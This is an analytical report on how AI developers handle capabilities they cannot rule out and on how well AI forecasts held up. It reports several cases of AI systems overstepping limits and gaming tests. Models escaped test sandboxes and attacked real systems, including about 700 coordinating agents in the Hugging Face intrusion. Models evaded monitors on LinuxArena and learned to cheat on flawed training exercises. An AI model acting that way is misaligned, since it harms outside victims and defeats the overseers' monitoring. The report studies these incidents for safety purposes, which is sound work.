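The developer usually estimates all three quantities itself, although it would bear only a small part of the harm. If it counted only its own losses, it would set the threshold for action too high. The rule can still show what a decision assumes. A developer that spends $50 million on safeguards when it puts the chance of a capability at 1% is acting as if the safeguards would avert at least $5 billion of harm if the capability exists.

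### Acting before the evidence was conclusive

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which were stricter than those for any of its earlier models. They were meant for a model that could "substantially increase" the ability of someone with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out for Opus 4 after trials of how far it helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, expert red-teaming, and virology and DNA-design tasks. In a press report copied on Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, says that Opus 4 advised novices better than earlier models did, and that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID. But good advice doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory, and a laboratory trial with real novices was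 still to come.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI defined High capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but it treated the system as High anyway and turned on the corresponding safeguards.

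The safeguards in these two decisions blocked a narrow range of requests and left the rest of the product usable, so even a small probability of the capability could justify them. The decisions are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if the precaution meant a long delay or no release.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, and Axios reported that it was slowing the release. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at that level. Two days later it began a limited release, reserving the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. If OpenAI had waited for a firm conclusion, its staff would have used a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days. The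 August announcement came soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which may have made the company more willing to pause work and slow the release.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. In the model's safety report, which thezvi quotes, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". The three thresholds are significant help for people planning high-impact cyberattacks, biological information with the potential for severe harm, and stealth and situational awareness that could let a model evade human oversight. Google added safeguards and a system for monitoring agents.

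Google's statement that Argon was "approaching" the threshold is weaker than OpenAI's about Astra, since a model can approach a threshold without reaching it. Google based its statement on a significant improvement over earlier Gemini models. The report is 217 pages long, but thezvi complains that he often could not tell what its scores meant, so readers may struggle to judge how close Argon came.

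In November, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for AI self-improvement, not just that it might have, as it had said before. thezvi reproduces OpenAI's list of tests, in which the model had to find out why research experiments had failed, write faster programs for OpenAI's chips, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained one on a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. thezvi considers the tests too narrow on their own but good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model internally. OpenAI released the model with more monitoring for misaligned behaviour, stronger containment during internal training and testing, and tighter limits on access to the versions that refuse less.

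The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High, although it scored almost the same as Astra on OpenAI's capability index. Other tests showed larger differences. When two models are this close in general ability, a small change in the threshold or the choice of tests could put them in the same category.

OpenAI has also started preparing for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology by working out four detailed scenarios. This kind of preparation makes precaution easier, because a developer that has already built its safeguards can apply them on weaker evidence without delaying a release.

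Ratings from different companies are hard to compare. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model for cybersecurity but put it in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers. The upper tier requires a model to conduct whole operations on its own and develop novel methods of attack, and Anthropic had not seen Mythos 5.1 do this. It added extra safeguards anyway. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in the same month, but the two companies define their scales differently, so the ratings do not show which model was more dangerous.

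### Why Anthropic's models fell short of CB-2

In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. Under Anthropic's definition, a model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it, instead of having to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists, to design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish. A model could therefore save such a team months of work without reaching the threshold.

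Anthropic explains its reasoning at length in the September system card for Mythos 5.1, which had modestly better biological capabilities than Mythos 5. The automated tests did little to exclude CB-2. In one, the model had to predict and design the behaviour of RNA sequences without knowing their biological purpose, and it matched the best of 57 people whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had tested since 2018. In another, it did better than a standard application of a specialised protein model at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient, so its decision depended largely on people who had worked with the model.

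Specialists scored the model's help from 0 to 4, where 3 meant help like a knowledgeable specialist's and 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median score was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

The testers also found four weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying:

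- The model recombined published ideas but rarely produced new ones.
- It went along with a user's plan instead of challenging it, and was too optimistic about obstacles.
- It sometimes misreported what scientific papers had concluded.
- It gave guesses as firm figures and wrote laboratory plans that ignored the stated limits on space and staff.

Users needed expertise to catch many of these errors. This is a good argument that the model hasn't reached CB-2, because a team that still needs a specialist to check the model hasn't replaced the specialist.

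A planning exercise gave less reassurance. Five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Each team had an expert in using language models and a biologist, who was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. But the task was defensive, and the specialists were ordinary ones, who are easier to replace than world-leading experts.

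Mythos 5.1 was plausibly below CB-2, but the evidence does not firmly rule out that it had crossed the threshold. None of the three chemistry experts gave the model the top score, but with so few experts, the formula for zero successes still allows that up to 63% of such experts would have done so. Many testers also used an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that this version had the same weaknesses in a more severe form, which modestly reduced Anthropic's confidence in the result.

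Anthropic nevertheless gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded restrictions on biological research as Mythos 5, which go beyond those on Opus 5. This is reasonable under the cost-harm rule, because a capability can be too unlikely to declare but still likely enough to guard against. However, outsiders can hold a company to a declared threshold more easily than to a voluntary safeguard.

### From "very low" to "low"

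Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. In August 2026, it raised this rating without having found a new capability.

| 2026 | Models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| July | Opus 5 | Very low |
| August | All current models, including Model 2 | Low |
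| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Anthropic made the August change because it was less certain after the unauthorised intrusions described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Next Web reports that the company thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

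Doubt about an argument is a good reason to raise a risk estimate that depends on it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and one in 100 if it isn't. (These numbers are invented.) If the company is 99% sure the argument is sound, the overall chance is about one in 5,000. If the incidents reduce its confidence to 90%, the overall chance rises to about one in 900. The estimate is more than five times as high, although nobody has learned anything new about what the models can do.

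thezvi agrees with "low" and points out that Anthropic could hardly have defended anything better. One part of its total is the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned, which the report itself rates as low. A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

The September rating followed a real change in capability. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on LinuxArena, one of the tests it uses to measure whether a model can do something harmful without a monitor noticing. With reasoning switched off, Mythos 5.1 escaped detection in 22% of attempts, even though Anthropic had moved to a stronger monitoring model. Mythos Preview had escaped detection in at most 15% of attempts against the older monitor. With reasoning switched on, Mythos 5.1 escaped detection in 13.9% of attempts. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly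 better at undermining its current oversight than Mythos Preview had been on release, and left the rating at "low".

The rating went up in August even though the measured capabilities had not changed. By September one of them had changed, but the rating stayed the same. Both decisions may be right, but a reader who followed only the ratings would be misled about how the models were changing.

### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

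The most serious criticism of these decisions is that developers can rewrite a threshold when a model gets near it. Anthropic's earlier definition of CB-2 focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that version 3.3 of the company's safety policy replaced this with a test of whether a model could substitute for a world-leading specialist. The change appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out about two weeks before the one for Mythos 5.

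A model that could significantly help well-resourced attackers sounds close to the threshold, if not over it, under the old wording, but can fall well short under the new one. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and the timing doesn't prove that the company made it to keep Mythos 5 below the threshold. The change also has a reasonable defence, because almost any good research tool gives an expert team some help, whereas testers can look for specific ways in which a model fails to replace a specialist. Anthropic could have answered much of the suspicion by judging Mythos 5 against both definitions and publishing both results.

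thezvi accepts that a company must sometimes be able to relax its rules, since otherwise it would never dare to make them strict. But he wants much stronger reasons for a change, especially when a release is pending, and thinks companies should sometimes honour a threshold even when doing so seems pointless. He no longer takes the thresholds literally. If a model crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, he would expect the company to adjust the threshold. If a model was obviously dangerous but technically below it, he would expect the company to act as if the model had crossed. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 fits the second of these expectations fairly well.

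According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the company's February 2026 policy also put less emphasis on whether a model had crossed a particular threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This lets a company use evidence that no single test captures, and Anthropic argues that its methods have to change as new evidence appears. But an overall assessment is harder to check. Writing about all the main developers, thezvi says the approach works for a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely for one that only wants to look safe.

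Words such as "low" make checking even harder, because people can take them to mean very different probabilities. The first version of the system card for Mythos 5 rated alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. If the ratings had been one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, readers would probably have seen at once that the difference mattered. Precise figures would have been hard to justify, but a range such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000" would have let readers see how much the August change meant.

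### Pressure to release and the cost of blocking

The developer that earns money from a release also decides whether the evidence permits it. thezvi expects companies in a hurry to talk themselves out of inconvenient rules. Earlier in the year, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi supported releasing that model under ASL-3 but warned that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

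Developers can point to decisions that required some sacrifice. OpenAI delayed Astra before it was sure that the model had reached Critical. Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, although this is weaker evidence of restraint, since the company told Axios that it often trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. thezvi thinks the main companies' release decisions have been reasonable so far, but he worries that they depend on the judgement of the people in charge, because no company is willing to bind itself in advance.

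Outside checks on that judgement were limited. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August Risk Report, but had not done so when the report came out. Anthropic asked a copy of Mythos 5 to compare the draft with internal messages, documents and code, and to look for omissions and misstatements. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and opens with an acknowledgement of the conflict of interest. Such a review can find factual errors quickly, but it is poor evidence about whether Claude models are trustworthy.

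Too much caution also has drawbacks, mostly for legitimate users. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model receives a million biology requests a day, of which ten are dangerous. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others will interrupt about 5,000 legitimate requests, or roughly 550 for each dangerous one it stops. If each interruption costs a user $5 in lost time, stopping one dangerous request costs about $2,800. That would be well worth it if the request might otherwise contribute to a pandemic, but not if the same information were in any textbook.

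Anthropic accepts that its filters for Fable 5.1 block some harmless cybersecurity work, and says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable. It reports that these filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to the older model Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions.

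Users also object when they can't tell that a safeguard is affecting their results. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would secretly alter requests and steer the model's answers, to avoid helping people develop competing frontier models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi calls this a serious mistake and reports that Anthropic reversed it within 48 hours, after strong criticism. Users now see when the system has switched them to Opus 4.8. Without that notice, a researcher might mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best and not think to seek access to the full model or use another tool.

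## Comparing the reasoning with what happened later

A developer that restricts a model because it can't rule out a capability, or releases one because its experts think the capability unlikely, may learn later whether the model had it. If somebody recorded enough of these judgements and compared them with later events, readers would know how far to trust new ones.

Nobody seems to have systematically compared the claims about unmeasured capabilities in system cards and risk reports with later events. The nearest substitutes are outside reviews and graded forecasts. Outside reviewers, such as METR in its review of Anthropic's staff survey, judge the quality of an argument, often before anyone can be sure whether its conclusion was right. Graded forecasts compare predictions with outcomes, but most concern things that outsiders can look up, such as test scores and company revenue.

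### Forecasts with known outcomes

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant subject, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the institute, found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

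In the institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecast for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems.

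Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The *AI 2027* writers graded their own scenario in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and again in August 2026. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial in which beginners attempted laboratory work.

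The table gives the median prediction where there were many forecasters.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament participants | 2022 | Scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test) | Much higher than predicted | Too low |
| Biology experts and superforecasters | Before April 2025 | AI matches the top virology team after 2030 | OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025 | Too late |
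| Panel of AI experts | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey | Too low |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | 62% on Cybench (cybersecurity) by the end of 2025 | 82% | Too low |
| Same | Same | 60% on OSWorld (using a computer) | 72.6% | Too low |
| Same | Same | 40% on FrontierMath | 40.7% | Very small |
| Same | Same | 88% on SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 80.9% | Too high |
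| Same | Same | $16 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Same | Same | 2% of Americans name technology as the top national problem | About 0.6% | Too high |
| *AI 2027* writers | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| Same | Same | Overall pace of progress | About 65% of the predicted pace, later about 75% | Too fast |
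| Participants in the laboratory trial survey | Second half of 2025 | 27% of beginners with AI complete three core tasks | 5.2% | Too high |

The virology prediction was off by at least five years, partly because the forecasters misjudged what models could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the first model to beat the median expert on this test came out in February 2024. o3 later outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* notes that public models had overtaken the experts many months before the test could confirm it. The forecasters were therefore extrapolating from capabilities that nobody had measured properly, as safety teams often have to.

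Experts in the same study gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model matched the top virology team. A model had done this by the time Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters about a similar disaster, yet the median estimate was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people. The later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage, which should, if anything, have made the estimate higher. People may overestimate how much a future test result will change their minds, which matters for any policy that relies on experts saying in advance what a result would mean.

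The programming forecast was less wrong than it looks. A reader pointed out in a comment under the article that the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. The forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. If GPT-5.2 had a 14% chance of solving each problem, it would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The experts were probably too pessimistic, since they did not expect 33% until the end of 2030, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

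Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological, chemical and nuclear harm from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI did so, and Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But OpenAI first applied the high level as a precaution, so the change shows how the company responded to uncertainty rather than what the models could do. The AI Futures Project makes the same questionable inference when it cites the stricter OpenAI and Anthropic safeguards as a sign that its prediction about bioweapon capabilities was on track.

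### How the AI 2027 writers graded themselves

The AI Futures Project compares the actual pace of change with the pace it predicted. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company's valuation would rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so the growth took about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year compared with a forecast of $18 billion.

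The overall figure depends on how the writers average these results. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. The individual predictions have a higher mean (75%) and median (84%) because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The writers prefer the lower figure because they consider computing power less central to AI progress, but choosing the higher one would also be reasonable.

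In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90% and used 75% for its own forecasts. It had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench forecast it had missed badly, and some predictions about computing power, so the new estimate does not show that progress had accelerated. It disclosed both changes. Its largest remaining error was about how much the public would worry about AI. The scenario had also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects in mid-2026, and the project judged that this had not happened.

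Even numerical predictions can be hard to grade. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the writers' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error. Cotra calculated in early 2026 that the trend since 2019 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Models seem to have passed that level by November, but on a changed set of tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about METR's time horizons for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Anyone grading such forecasts needs a rule for which set of tasks counts.

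### The trial with laboratory beginners

Most biology evaluations test what a model knows or how well it plans. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested uplift (how much better people do with a model than without it) in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Participants worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

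Of the 153 participants, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

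This result is consistent with a wide range of true effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The designers had chosen the sample size assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

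The trial shows that forecasters overestimated how many beginners would succeed. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, as the median forecaster predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The evidence against their view of AI's effect is much weaker. They predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the confidence interval. Virologists made the least accurate predictions of success, at 30% without AI and 40% with it. But their ratio was only 1.33, so they may have judged the effect of AI better than the difficulty of the work.

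Other results suggest that AI gave modest help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated from all the tasks combined that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

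The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, weaknesses that later models may not share. GPT-5 arrived only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A determined attacker could practise for months with a newer model. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and let people do the steps separately, so a real attempt would be harder in those respects.

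Beginners gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies tested different people on different tasks, so they can't show exactly how much of the help is lost in laboratory work. They do show that a safety team shouldn't assume the same gain in both settings.

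Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help beginners. The trial's result does not show that this was a mistake, because it is consistent with AI more than doubling a beginner's chance of success.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. For a repeat of the trial, their median forecast for the group with AI was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Running that repeat would show whether they had learned from their first error or overreacted to it.

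### Misuse that Anthropic has observed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development and distillation (training one model on another's answers). In the cyber cases, a political activist and several criminals each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic believes such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This supports the threat model in which AI gives unskilled attackers the abilities of experts.

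The cases also suggest that this threat model is too narrow. The clinic software company left intelligence services out of its scenario because they already employ experts. Yet in one of Anthropic's cases, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage used AI to automate much of its work and targeted more than 20 organisations. Such a group gains speed and scale even if its experts learn little from the AI.

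The company also assumed that the main obstacle was writing an attack program. Anthropic considers AI's effect on the rest of the operation more important, because it lets attackers work faster and reach more targets with fewer people. A test that measured only how well a model writes attack programs would miss most of this effect.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they do not show how common such misuse is. The company can see only the misuse it detects on its own services. It judges how much AI helped attackers without comparing them with similar attackers who had no AI. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the cases involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models. This could be because the safeguards on those models worked, attackers had less access to them, or Anthropic missed some misuse.

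### What the 2026 incidents revealed about the tests

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that models had acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Safety teams had anticipated much of what happened, as the table shows.

| Ability or conduct | Had researchers hypothesised it? | Had tests measured it? | What was surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer systems | Yes, including in the 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues | Yes, many cyber tests measure this | The victims were real |
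| Causing harm to complete a narrow task | Yes | Anthropic had described it in earlier system cards | It continued on the live internet |
| Explaining away signs that a target is real | Yes, as a form of motivated reasoning | Anthropic had described motivated reasoning in earlier system cards | A false statement in the test instructions may have encouraged it |
| Escaping a sealed test environment | Yes | Partly, because Anthropic had used models to look for weaknesses in its own environments | OpenAI's models used a flaw that nobody had known about |
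| Coordinating with hundreds of other agents | Mostly in general terms | Very little, because most tests score one agent at a time | The number of agents involved |

The developers used tests to measure danger but did too little to guard against harm from the tests themselves. Anthropic admits that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. It had watched some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. It had also relied largely on a single layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment.

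Anthropic now thinks cyber tests are unusually likely to produce such incidents, because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Testers also run them many thousands of times. If one run in 10,000 went badly wrong, for example, there would be a 39% chance of at least one incident in 5,000 runs. Anthropic has asked outside testers to confirm that each task is possible, because models often look for another route when it isn't. It also wants instructions to say "you should not access the internet" instead of claiming that the model has no access, since that claim may be false.

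The largest surprise came from METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's August report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

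Coordination undermines a common way of interpreting test results. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way past some barrier. If they work separately, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, but on average only about one gets through. If they can share what they find, one success may let all 1,200 through. An agent tested alone would almost always fail, and the result would not reveal this risk. More benchmarks in which several models interact, like the one Yu and colleagues found, might have given some warning.

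Anthropic also ran an experiment to test its suspicion that models behave this way because of flawed training exercises, in which a model can earn a reward by cheating. In April 2026, it had paused changes to its exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. After the incidents, it trained a model on 80 exercises that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

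This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic says other causes may have contributed. The good results from the public models are also only weak reassurance, because other Claude models had taken unauthorised actions against real systems. A safe result in a simulation may therefore partly reflect differences between the simulation and the real situation.

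### Whether forecasters make the same mistake each time

People may tend to underestimate how fast models improve on tests and overestimate the real-world effects. Epoch AI quotes a similar view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict.

The evidence gives the first half some support. Forecasters were clearly wrong on eight of the benchmarks in the table of forecasts, and on seven of those they expected too little progress. If errors in each direction were equally likely and independent, seven or more out of eight would go the same way only about 7% of the time. But the errors are not independent, because the same advance can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. On the exception, SWE-bench Verified, two separate sets of forecasters expected too much progress.

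Accuracy also seems to depend on who makes the forecast. The tournament participants and the biology experts badly underestimated progress. The AI Digest respondents, who mostly expected transformative AI soon, were close on several benchmarks. *AI 2027* predicted even faster progress and overestimated the pace overall. A safety team that adjusted every forecast upwards would improve some of them and make others worse.

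The second half of the pattern isn't a general rule. Forecasters expected too much success from laboratory beginners and too much public concern about AI, and *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. But the AI Digest respondents predicted only about half of the companies' actual revenue. The intrusions of 2026 were also real effects, although nobody in these surveys had given a probability for them that can now be graded.

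A more useful distinction may be between effects that depend on people or physical work and effects that software can produce alone. A beginner in a laboratory has to handle cells and notice mistakes, which takes practice however good the advice is. An AI agent that attacks a computer network can act on its own plans immediately. This difference would explain why AI helped so little in the laboratory trial and so much in the cyber cases. But the distinction rests on a handful of examples, and someone who had seen different ones might have chosen another distinction.

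### Why some errors stay hidden

A forecast that AI will reach a capability after 2030 can be proved wrong at any time before then, but a forecast that AI will reach it by 2030 can't be proved wrong until 2030. The forecasts already known to be wrong in late 2026 will therefore include a disproportionate number that underestimated how fast AI would progress. The biology study asked about 13 possible capabilities, and most experts expected them to arrive between 2030 and 2040. By the time the institute published the results, models had reached one and probably a second. The experts may still turn out to have expected some of the other 11 too early.

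Claims that a model can't do something have the opposite problem, because they may look correct for years after they become false. Suppose developers make 100 such claims and 20 are wrong. If each error has a 30% chance of being discovered and published within a year, readers will learn of about six and see an error rate of 6% instead of 20%. Near misses are even less likely to become public, since people outside the company may not know that anything happened. Anthropic looked for its own intrusions only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

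People also choose which forecasts to revisit. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster scores ten January predictions five months early. The forecaster did this after concluding that AI had disproved one of them, that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. On closer examination, it was less clear than it had seemed that this prediction had failed.

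Publishing every prediction reduces this bias. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) page lists every forecast from an annual review of the field, with a verdict and a reason for each. Its editors do not change the wording after publication. They have graded 69 forecasts, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The ten for 2025 did worse, with two hits, five partly right and three misses. The editors grade their own work and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial verdicts. Counting all 13 of those as misses gives a success rate of 48%, and counting them all as hits gives 67%.

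### What makes a claim checkable

A claim that others can check needs a date, a number, a named observation and someone outside the organisation to score it. If the claim has no date, the forecaster can always say the event is still to come. The date also has to be near enough to be useful, since a claim about 2035 cannot help anyone decide how much to trust a release in 2027.

People can score even an uncertain forecast if it is stated as a probability, which they can't do with a rating such as "low". The Brier score, a standard method, takes the probability someone gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The AI Digest respondents gave median probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its risk levels for cybersecurity, for biological, chemical and nuclear harm,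 and for model autonomy. All three events happened, so the scores are 0.16, 0.49 and about 0.12. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

Even when a forecast gives a number, events may be too rare to show who was right. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. If no epidemic happened, it would take almost 250 years for the record to favour the first expert by 20 to 1. For very rare harms, it is better to check the steps that lead to them, for example by measuring how many beginners succeed in a laboratory.

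The observation has to be specific enough that people who disagree about AI will agree on whether it has happened. For a benchmark, that means naming the version, the set of problems and the tools a model may use. It also helps to choose an observation that no developer controls. The AI Digest survey's fourth question about OpenAI's risk levels covered persuasion, but nobody could score it because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

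An outside scorer matters most when the result is ambiguous. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) independently grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can check the grading.

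The clinic software company could apply all four requirements to its belief that the AI model probably can't write attack programs. It might publish this claim: "There is at most a 12% chance that, by 30 June 2027, testers at a named university using this version of the model will turn any of the next 30 updates into a working attack program within a day." The university would run the test in a sealed network and publish the result. One test could not show whether 12% was right. But if the company made 20 separate claims at that probability, it should expect two or three of the events to happen. If 12% was right for each claim, six or more would happen only about 3% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to think the company was underestimating its models.
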